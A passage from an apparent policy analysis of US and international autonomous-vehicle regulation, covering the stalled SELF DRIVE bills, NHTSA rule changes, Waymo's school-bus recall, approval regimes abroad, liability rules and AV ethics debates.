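About 40,000 people a year died on American roads in this period, so saving 63 lives would have been a real gain but would have reduced that total by only about 0.16 percent.

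The limit applied to each year's production, so a company's fleet could have grown from year to year. A company that started in 2019 and built every car the House bill allowed would have had 275,000 by 2022. If it had kept them all running through 2024, they would have covered at most 55 billion miles over the six years. Human drivers would have caused about 690 deaths over that distance, a quarter of one percent of the 278,000.

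This estimate could be too low. The limit applied to each company separately, so three companies might have tripled the figure. A car that avoided other people's mistakes as well as its own would also prevent more deaths than expected from its share of the miles. But no company, Waymo included, had close to 275,000 working driverless cars.

Frazier and Thierer have a better reply. They write that the cars' training becomes "richer and more nuanced" as more of them hit the road. On this view, the 63 deaths matter less than the years of lost learning, because an earlier start would have made every later fleet larger and safer. RAND's comparison of early and late introduction depended on the same mechanism.

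If driverless cars eventually drive half of the three trillion miles that Americans travel each year, and halve the deaths in those miles, they would save about 9,500 lives a year. A law that moved the whole process forward by one year would eventually have saved about that many people, far more than any estimate that counts only the first exempted cars. So if the bills would have brought the technology forward by even a few months, Frazier and Thierer are right that the bills' failure led to thousands of deaths.

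The record contains no evidence that the lack of a federal law held the cars back. Companies learn as much from a mile driven by a car with an unused steering wheel as from a mile driven by a car without one, and Waymo gained its experience in conventional cars. A federal law might have attracted more investment, but Ford, Volkswagen and GM put billions of dollars into self-driving companies without one and still gave up. A law could also have delayed the cars, if crashes of immature ones had set off the backlash that RAND's Nidhi Kalra warned of.

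The rise in road deaths after 2017, which Frazier and Thierer also cite, is not evidence either way. Driverless cars had carried almost nobody before then, so their absence cannot explain the increase.

In both scenarios, the modest increase suggested in 2016 to the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would have been worth adopting, though for a smaller gain than its supporters expected. If driverless cars had arrived in 2020, companies with unusual designs would have needed more vehicles than the limit allowed, and NHTSA could have required data from them in return for raising it. Because the cars arrived late, the higher limit would have gone mostly unused and done little harm. Preemption on the 2017 terms was not worth adopting in either case, because it would have removed state rules before there was a federal standard to replace them. The bills' most valuable provision was compulsory safety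 reports, and the debate about getting the cars on the road sooner has largely ignored their loss.

### Congress and NHTSA in 2026

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, reintroduced their bill in 2020, 2021 and 2026. The new SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that their system is safe enough. Once NHTSA had it on file, states could no longer regulate the vehicle, though they might keep some rules for vehicles already in use. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the company would certify its own safety case. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit their cases routinely.

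A House subcommittee advanced the bill by only 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026. Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and voted against it, although she expected the two parties to agree eventually. Opponents objected to preemption, as in 2018, and to insufficient data reporting. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more information about cars that stop unexpectedly and block emergency crews. That spring, the full committee included no major AV provisions in its part of the national transportation bill.

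Driverless trucks had an easier time. On May 22 the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, by 62 votes to 2. As Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe it, the bill would:

- give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which makers must show, in a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver;
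- keep a person on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children;
- require remote staff who may have to drive to hold the proper license and work in the United States, and count their monitoring time toward the legal limit on driving hours;
- turn the reporting duties in NHTSA's Standing General Order into permanent rules.

The truck section probably won support because it gave the skeptics more. It sets a safety test that a truck has to pass and gives unions and safety groups seats on the committee that will recommend further rules. Its preemption clause applies existing limits on state truck safety rules to driverless trucks, rather than creating a new ban on state regulation. The SELF DRIVE Act would have taken powers from the states in exchange for a document that the company itself certifies. Safety groups still object that the truck bill weakens truck safety standards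 and clears the way for untested AVs (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Congress extended the existing transportation law only until December 11 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). After the Democrats won the House in November, transportation reformers urged them to drop the bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the transportation committee, replied that he would not start from scratch because there was not enough time.

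NHTSA has begun to remove the need for exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, while keeping the requirements for how well the cars stop. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists similar changes for wipers, gear shifts, mirrors and lights, and says that "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary" once the changes are complete. An interim rule also lets companies apply for exemptions for cars they have already built. The old standards remain in force until the new ones are final, as NHTSA pointed out when it opened the Cybercab investigation.

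None of these changes required Congress, and NHTSA could have begun most of them soon after 2016, when it identified the problem in its policy. In 2022 it adapted its crash protection standards to cars without steering wheels, but it left the rules on brake pedals and mirrors for later.

A standard for the driving itself will take longer. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather the data. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said in an interview that he wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Once the standard exists, it will preempt any state standard that differs from it under the 1966 statute. The preemption that stalled the 2017 bills could therefore happen without a new law, but a federal standard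 would replace the state rules.

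## What became of the idea of approving the cars before they were used?

American companies would certify their own cars even under a federal standard for driving. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation considered having NHTSA check the software before the public rode in the cars. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* on the idea listed five new authorities, five tools and two ways to find expert staff, all for discussion only. Congress has granted none of the powers that needed a new law. Several other governments did adopt some form of approval, so their results can now be compared with the American ones.

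### The powers under discussion

Full pre-market approval would have made it illegal to sell an AV until NHTSA had tested a prototype and approved it. NHTSA would have judged the whole vehicle, including how it drove, which no standard covered. The U.S. Department of Transportation thought government approval might win the public's trust and so bring the cars into use sooner.

The department also gave reasons to doubt the idea. There were no agreed metrics or test procedures, so NHTSA would at first have had to rely on "engineering judgment", and companies would have struggled to predict its decisions. The change would have required a new law and "a large increase in Agency resources". A slow review could also have delayed production of each year's new models.

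Under a hybrid system, companies would have certified that their vehicles met the existing standards, and NHTSA, or an outside expert under its supervision, would have approved only the features that no standard covered. Whenever NHTSA wrote a standard for one of those features, companies would have begun certifying it themselves. The Department of Transportation already ran a similar system for hazardous materials. Shippers certify most goods themselves, but explosives need a review by an independent body and then the government's approval, which can carry conditions, expire or be withdrawn.

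The hybrid approach suited an uncertain timetable because the government's share of the work would shrink as knowledge grew. But in 2016 NHTSA would have had to start with the hardest part, the driving software, and the lack of metrics would have hampered it almost as much as under full approval.

The department distinguished approval from "safety assurance", in which companies submit tests and risk analyses before release but do not have to wait for approval. NHTSA could have required much of this without a new law, but it asked for the voluntary letter instead.

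Cease-and-desist authority would have let the Secretary of Transportation immediately restrict or stop any practice that posed an "imminent hazard", after a quick hearing for the company. This too needed a new law.

Software updates raised a different problem, because a company certifies a car when it builds it, but an update can change how the car drives years later. NHTSA could already order a recall if an update created a safety defect, but it had no routine way to check updated cars. The department suggested using simulation for this.

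The department also wanted to vary its tests, because on a fixed course a company could program its car to brake where the dummy pedestrian always appeared, whether or not the sensors had detected it. It noted that companies had already gamed emissions tests. The law requires safety standards to be "objective", which since the 1970s had meant that a test must give identical results under identical conditions. The department believed NHTSA could vary the course under existing law, but suggested that Congress remove any doubt.

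### A recall, step by step

The United States kept self-certification and relied on recalls to deal with faulty driving software. Waymo's trouble with school buses is the fullest test of that approach. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the signals end.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
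| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the driverless fleet |
| September 22 | A Waymo in Atlanta stops for a school bus, then drives around it near children who are getting off |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation because of a media report about Atlanta |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
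| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus that is loading students |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the fault involved an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new prediction software, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

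Approval before release might well have missed this fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations came to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Some violations surely went uncited, but a test drive of a few thousand miles would still have been unlikely to find the problem. A test built around school buses might have found it if the examiners had varied the traffic and the length of the stop, because the fault depended on the car's estimate that it was blocking someone.

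Approving the original car would not have caught the fault, because by Waymo's account it appeared only with the August 2025 release. More generally, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining a model for a new task changes its behavior and makes earlier validation obsolete. But Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding on it, and requiring government approval for every update could have kept the faulty software on the road longer.

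The recall system worked well in some ways. Waymo started updating its cars about six weeks after the first known incident, and no owner had to take a car to a garage. NHTSA also put the defect and its cause on the public record, which it would not have done with an ordinary software update.

The problem was easier to notice because school buses carry cameras and school districts keep count. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most kinds of bad driving aren't recorded this way. A car could regularly drive a little too close to cyclists for a long time before anyone outside the company noticed.

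The software fix also did not address every cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that on January 12 a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software update can easily leave mistakes by remote staff uncorrected.

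NHTSA says that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true if later updates solved the problem. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and it opened the query almost a year after the fix.

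### The missing power to stop a car

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in late 2025 Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law. The district said Waymo refused. According to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, NHTSA emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had "ceased operations during these times as requested" or planned to. The district reported another incident a week later.

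With the cease-and-desist authority that the department described in 2016, NHTSA could have ordered the pause. Waymo could have argued that a fault that had injured nobody was not an imminent hazard, and it might have won. But the district was asking only for a pause of a few hours a day, around schools, until someone had checked the fix. A power that NHTSA seldom used would have been almost no burden if driverless cars came late, and regulators would have badly needed it if thousands of immature ones had appeared in 2020. This proposal held up, and Congress could still adopt it.

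Companies sometimes impose such limits on themselves. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep going at speed. It had no permanent fix yet, so it restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). That spring it had tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. Both steps narrowed the cars' operational design domain. A regulator with emergency powers would probably have ordered the same thing, but here Waymo decided when to act and how far to go.

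Other recalls have been little more than paperwork, which informs the public but protects nobody when it is filed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that in May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 vehicles over software that predated a November 2024 release.

### Governments that required approval

The European Union already approved ordinary cars before sale, so it had less to change. Since 2022 a company has been able to get approval for the driving system of a fully automated vehicle, but each vehicle type is limited to 1,500 registrations a year across the Union. The European Commission planned to have rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024 but missed that date. In March 2026 it amended the law to begin lifting the cap for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometers an hour (European Commission, *Commission Implementing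 Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, 2026).

The parking rules deal with two of the American worries of 2016. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios, so a company cannot just prepare for a known course. The authority can also hand the assessment to an outside testing body, called a "technical service", so it needs fewer engineers of its own. Separate United Nations rules, which the EU applies to new types of car, require manufacturers to run an audited system for software updates and to go back to the authority when an update affects something it approved.

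In 2021, before the EU acted, Germany passed a law that lets Level 4 vehicles operate without a driver in defined areas. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the area, and a qualified person must supervise remotely and be able to switch the system off. The law is still in force, but by the end of 2025 no company was running a commercial driverless taxi service under it.

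Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorization for a vehicle to count as self-driving, and a license for companies that operate vehicles with nobody responsible on board. The safety principles behind the authorization must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. Regulators can also suspend an authorization once the cars are in use. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government was aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

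California approves operations more than vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, while the state's taxi regulator controls passenger service. A company that wants to work in a new area needs further permission. The state can also take a permit away, as it did with Cruise.

Chinese cities follow a similar path. A company usually starts with safety staff in the car, then removes them, then asks for permission to charge fares. The city controls the zone and often the number of vehicles. National ministries run a separate program for cars that the public can buy, and in December 2025 they approved the first two Level 3 models for limited stretches of road.

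In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. The first, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and covers cars, buses and trucks. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States, can write into their own law. Companies need an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and continued monitoring after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after adoption.

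The forum spent roughly ten years on the technical regulation and never found the single measure of safety that NHTSA lacked in 2016. It chose instead to have examiners judge the company's argument and evidence, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This makes approval possible but still relies on the examiner's judgment, which was the department's original objection. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules as a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

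The timing was deliberate. In 2024 the chair of the group drafting the rules set a target of mid-2026, and the group met it. According to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*, the group's secretary argued that it was normal to settle rules before a technology arrives, and that the forum had done the same for electric vehicles.

### How many cars approval let through

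| Place | What a company needs | Driverless taxis on the road |
|---|---|---|
| California | Staged permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | A little over 2,100 Waymos in September 2026 |
| Other American states with Waymo service | Little or no approval of the driving software | About 1,700 Waymos in September 2026 |
| China | City permits in stages, usually for set zones | Roughly 3,000 at the end of 2025 among the three largest companies, including some abroad |
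| European Union, including Germany | Approval of the driving system, with a yearly cap per type | No large fleet by the end of 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Authorization of the vehicle and a license for the operator | None in full commercial service by the end of 2025 |

California and China required approval, and they still had the largest fleets of driverless cars. Both let companies begin with a few cars in a small area and expanded the permission as the companies' records grew. Europe demanded more of companies at the start, when they had the least evidence to offer.

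The permits do not explain the whole difference, because Waymo, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all began in their home countries. No European fleet had come near the annual cap of 1,500 cars per type by the end of 2025, so the cap had not yet blocked any. It could still discourage investment, because companies have to plan for the fleet they would need if they succeeded. Registering Waymo's fleet of 3,800 in Europe would take more than two and a half years' allowance if the cars were all one type.

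Requiring full approval by NHTSA from 2016 would have worked badly whether the cars came early or late. If they had come in 2020, a few examiners without agreed tests would have had to either approve a line of applicants without proper testing or hold them all back. Because the cars came late, the agency would have built an expensive testing program years before it had much to test. The European rules would also have failed if the cars had come early, because the rules did not exist until 2022.

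Staged permits like California's held up. Regulators only have to decide whether the record justifies the next step, without settling how safe a car is. The permits also cost little while there are few applicants. But California's regulators made these decisions with less technical expertise than a federal agency could have gathered. That is a reason to favor the hybrid the department sketched, which would use a supervised outside expert and permission that can expire.

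### Who would have done the checking

The 2016 policy said that people who understood driving software were scarce and that companies were competing for them. The department wanted authority to hire directly, make fixed-term appointments and pay more flexibly, and it warned that NHTSA might otherwise have to depend on contractors. It also proposed a network of outside experts who would answer technical questions without giving policy advice.

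NHTSA did slowly build some expertise. In 2021 it brought in Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, as a safety adviser. Two years later it set up a small office for automation safety. In February 2025 the new administration dismissed several of that office's few specialists, and by mid-year NHTSA had lost more than a quarter of its workforce to dismissals and buyouts.

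NHTSA's workload grew in the meantime. Waymo's fleet more than doubled between May 2025 and September 2026, and the agency took on the school bus query and the Cybercab investigation while rewriting old standards and starting on new ones for driving. The staff losses may have slowed some of the agency's work, though nobody has shown that they delayed the check on Waymo's repair.

The advice to hire experts held up better than any of the proposed approval schemes. Specialists hired in 2016 would have been ready for driverless cars in 2020. As it turned out, they would have had years of work to do on crashes involving Level 2 systems and on the exemption petitions from GM and Nuro.

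## Did early rules on liability and ethics last?

Liability law decides who pays for the crashes that vehicle approvals and inspections fail to prevent. Britain settled that question for self-driving cars in 2018, when it had none. At the time, the government wanted fully self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2021, according to *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Germany had already published rules on whom a car should protect when it cannot avoid hitting somebody, which was an even more speculative question.

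### The British insurance rule

After an ordinary British road accident, the victim claims against the driver and the driver's insurer pays. If nobody was driving, the victim would have to sue the car's manufacturer or software developer, which might be abroad. Such product liability claims are expensive in Britain and seldom succeed, as the legal scholar James Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*.

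Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the government keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some situations. If a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay for the deaths, injuries and property damage, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame. Once the amount is final, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

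| What the car was doing | Who pays the victim | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A person was driving | The driver's insurer | That the driver was at fault |
| A person was supervising driver assistance | The driver's insurer, or the manufacturer if the driver was not at fault | That the driver was at fault, or that the car was defective |
| A listed car was driving itself | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident |

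The rule held up because a crash triggers the insurer's duty, whenever the cars arrive. It doesn't mention any sensor, speed or number of vehicles. This part of the Act took effect in April 2021, so if the cars had come that year, their victims would have had a claim from the start. By the end of 2025 the government had not listed any vehicles, so the rule had never been used, but it had cost almost nothing.

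Some of the details aged less well. Goudkamp warned that the Act was so brief, with only eight sections on automated vehicles, that it might be out of date before the cars appeared. It does not require anyone to keep the data that would show whether the car or the person was driving. It also covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. If driver assistance fails too suddenly for even an attentive driver to react, a pedestrian who is hit has no claim under the Act or against the driver. The Act also lets insurers limit cover for owners who skip a critical software update, which matters for private cars but much less for a taxi company that updates its own fleet.

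Goudkamp also questions the fairness of the rule. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car gets compensation without proving fault, while one hit by a human driver usually has to prove it. Which kind of car hits them is a matter of luck. If an insurer cannot recover the compensation from a foreign manufacturer, British motorists will pay for it through their premiums. Parliament probably accepted the unequal treatment of pedestrians to reassure the public about self-driving cars, and the difference will matter less as those cars become common.

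The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 kept the insurer's duty but replaced the list with government authorization, as the official law reform bodies had recommended. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Parliament could change how a car qualifies without changing the rule on who pays, which is a good sign for the original design.

### Leaving it to the courts

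In its guide for policymakers, RAND expected liability to shift from drivers to manufacturers, and worried that manufacturers would hold back safer cars as a result. If an automatic brake prevented 80 percent of a certain kind of crash, people hurt in the other 20 percent could sue because the brake failed. A company that considered only its legal costs might leave the brake out, even though it would save many lives.

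The guide considered several remedies. Congress could limit manufacturers' liability, as it had for nuclear power in 1957 and vaccines in 1986, or have federal standards override state lawsuits. Legislators could also treat the human as the driver no matter how much the car did. RAND concluded that none of these remedies was clearly justified yet, because lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful. RAND preferred to let judges weigh a technology's benefits against its costs when they decide whether a design is defective.

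The guide acknowledged that even this has a drawback. A company might choose the less safe of two systems even when the safer one costs only slightly more. If the court compares the company's system only with human drivers, the company wins either way and has little reason to pick the safer one.

RAND also predicted lawsuits over cars that drive while a person supervises. The best-known one so far arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road, but he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

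In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash. The award was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal has powerful supporters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes that the jury mainly blamed the driver. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want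 the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to the $42.6 million in compensation, that limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

The verdict concerns driver assistance, so it is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a car with nobody at the wheel. It does test RAND's predictions, one of which failed. RAND expected manufacturers to protect themselves in court by understating what their systems could do, but Tesla named its system Autopilot. In another fatal case, a California judge let a misrepresentation claim over that name and Elon Musk's public statements go ahead, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled the case in September 2026, before a jury could hear it.

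The Florida case also shows how slowly courts work. More than seven years after the crash, nobody knows what Tesla will finally pay, although McGee settled with the victims separately. In Britain, McGee's ordinary insurer would have had to pay because McGee was clearly at fault, and nobody would have had to judge Autopilot's design first. The British Act would not have applied, since it excludes cars that need monitoring.

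Disputes like this depend on the car's own records. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the Key Largo crash, and that an expert working for the victims later recovered it from the car's computer. Such data can also clear a manufacturer. After a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). A rule requiring companies to preserve this data and hand it over would have been useful from the day they first sold driver assistance.

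Cases about driverless cars are at an earlier stage. In San Francisco, a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo after a passenger opened a taxi's door in her path. Her lawyer's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Noosha, 2025) accuses the company of battery, inflicting emotional distress, negligence and selling a defective product. Advocate's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for injury lawyers, recommends combining legal theories in this way because such cases are unlikely to fit just one. It adds that in a negligence claim, the court examines how the system behaved, not what a person decided.

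RAND's advice against protecting manufacturers from lawsuits held up. Waymo expanded to 14 cities without such protection, while Britain, despite its clear liability rule, had no commercial service by the end of 2025, so fear of liability was evidently not what held the cars back. If many immature cars had been on the roads in 2020, protection would have removed a reason for caution when it mattered most. But RAND's guide offered little to victims who cannot wait years for a judgment. Governments can combine the two approaches by having an insurer pay victims quickly and letting the companies argue about fault afterward.

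### Should the company pay for every crash?

Andrew Miller, who writes about new forms of transport, wants to go further than either approach. In a debate reported by Harvard Law School, he argued for a single rule, under which a company that runs automated cars certifies their safety itself and takes responsibility for "any incident on the road." Regulators would not have to understand the software, and a company with more crashes would pay more. Like the British rule, this would work whenever the cars arrived.

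Holding the company liable also suits self-driving cars because they arrived as company taxis, which have no private owner to share the blame. RAND's guide had already mentioned that manufacturers might sell rides instead of cars, which would let them insure their own customers and keep the savings as crashes declined.

Taken literally, however, Miller's rule would make companies pay mostly for other people's driving, since the Waymo was the main contributor to few of the crashes in the IIHS study. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Waymo's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If Waymo had to pay for crashes like this, reckless drivers would pay less for the damage they cause, and taxi fares would rise to cover it. The British rule avoids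 this because the insurer pays only if the automated car at least partly caused the accident.

Another objection is that damages are paid only after someone is injured, and a start-up may not have the money. Compulsory insurance solves only the second problem. Miller cited Cruise as a company destroyed by one bad crash, but California's suspension of its permits hurt Cruise far more than its payment to the victim, which was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. Miller's single rule would not have required those permits.

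Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School, the other speaker, thought regulators should reflect what their residents want. He said Arizonans care more about economic opportunity and are willing to rely on liability, while Californians put safety first, and that neither is wrong. His view is reasonable as long as the people who bear the risk are the ones who chose the policy.

### Choosing between victims

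The German ethics commission of 2017 put people before property and barred software from choosing victims by age or sex. It also ruled that software may not offset one victim against another, though programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be acceptable. The commission thought that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to standardize in advance, and it wanted engineers to design cars that avoid such situations.

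These rules lasted. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires software to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. But no commercial taxi service was running under that law by the end of 2025, so the rules had not been tested in a real case.

The largest study of public opinion on the subject is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in 2016. In each of a session's 13 scenarios, visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, with each option killing different people or animals. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

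Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger character than an older one. Preferences varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, for example.

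The experiment measured the preferences of visitors to a website, who were disproportionately young, male and educated. It could not show what a car should do. The result on age contradicts the German rule, as the researchers noted. They did not propose that governments follow the majority, but thought officials should know when a rule would be unpopular and be ready to explain it.

Forced choices between victims have hardly mattered in practice. In the fatal Tempe crash, Uber's software never predicted that Elaine Herzberg would cross the car's path. Cruise's taxi dragged a woman because it did not recognize that she was underneath. Waymo's cars passed school buses because they misjudged whether they were in the way. A car that has time to compare two victims usually has time to brake, and one that detects them too late can do neither. Real software also never identifies who is in the road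 with the certainty that visitors to the Moral Machine had. A company could conceal a forced choice in the confidential part of a crash report, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

Defenders of this research reply that the dilemma simplifies a choice that every car makes all the time. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, compare it to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some trucks. Over many crashes, the bars shift harm from the people inside to those outside, though nobody who fits them decides to kill a particular pedestrian. Similarly, a car that keeps a little farther from trucks may pass a little closer to cyclists, which affects who gets hurt over millions of miles.

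This defence works well for studying how cars distribute risk, but less well for asking whether to spare a doctor or a homeless person. Engineers have to decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist, so an experiment on that would have been more useful to them.

The dilemma also has some legal relevance. Goudkamp asks whether a crash still counts as an "accident" under the British Act if a programmer has instructed the car to hit a pedestrian rather than endanger its passengers. If it does not, the insurer might not have to pay, though Parliament could easily remove that doubt.

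### The ethical questions that did come up

The ethics item in the 2016 U.S. policy was closer to the real problems. The department wrote that drivers' goals of safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict. Its example was a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle on a road where the law forbids crossing the center line. It asked companies to resolve such conflicts "consciously and intentionally", and to do so openly, with input from regulators, passengers and other road users. The 2017 guidance dropped the topic.

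Companies went on making these decisions without the public. Fagan described a driverless car in San Francisco that began to move before the last pedestrian had reached the curb, which Fagan said breaks California law. The cars originally obeyed such rules strictly, but human drivers do not, and a car that sticks out makes for "a miserable experience". Letting the cars bend these rules may be a sensible compromise, since an overcautious car can also cause crashes, but pedestrians had no say in it. In November 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) still called for rules on what the cars should do in exceptional situations.

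The department's request would have been worth keeping on either timeline, because test cars face these conflicts from their first day on a public road. But it needed to be more specific. It could have asked companies to publish a short list of the traffic laws their cars may break, and under what conditions, so that a regulator could object to particular items.

How much risk to accept is also an ethical question, and it is often hidden in a technical setting. Uber chose not to let its software brake hard before an imminent crash. This avoided sudden stops for false alarms, but it put the risk of a real emergency on pedestrians and an inattentive operator. The German commission had proposed a general rule that authorities should license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The principle is sound, but officials could not have measured in advance whether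 cars met it, or whether they met RAND's 10 percent threshold.

While the evidence accumulates, some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi has at least agreed to ride in one, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests, and Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car when a Tesla customer's Autopilot failed to stop. A state can't get every pedestrian's consent, but it can limit how many people are exposed to the software before it has a track record, as California does with its staged permits.

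## Were the warnings about traffic, cities and jobs borne out?

City planners and labor economists worried less about bad driving, which permits and liability rules address, than about the chance that cheap automated travel would clog the streets and put millions of drivers out of work. Their warnings mostly assumed large numbers of AVs, which no country had by late 2026, so some remain untested. Others came true on a small scale. Cities also had trouble with AVs that stopped and would not move, a problem planners had said little about.

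### Miles with nobody aboard

The most detailed traffic warning came from Fulton, Mason and Meroux (2017), in *Three Revolutions in Urban Transportation*. They worked at the University of California, Davis, and at the Institute for Transportation and Development Policy, a nonprofit that promotes public transport and cycling. The three revolutions were electric cars, automated cars and shared trips. They modeled city travel up to 2050 with none of these, with only electric and automated cars, and with all three.

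Fulton and colleagues projected that if cars became electric and automated but people shared few trips, the world's cities would have 2.1 billion cars in 2050, up from about 750 million. If people also shared trips, cities would have about 500 million cars and save nearly $5 trillion a year compared with current trends. The difference comes from people's behavior, since someone who can work or sleep in a car minds a long trip less, and an owner can send the car on errands by itself. They estimated the extra travel at 15 to 20 percent, with a wide range of uncertainty.

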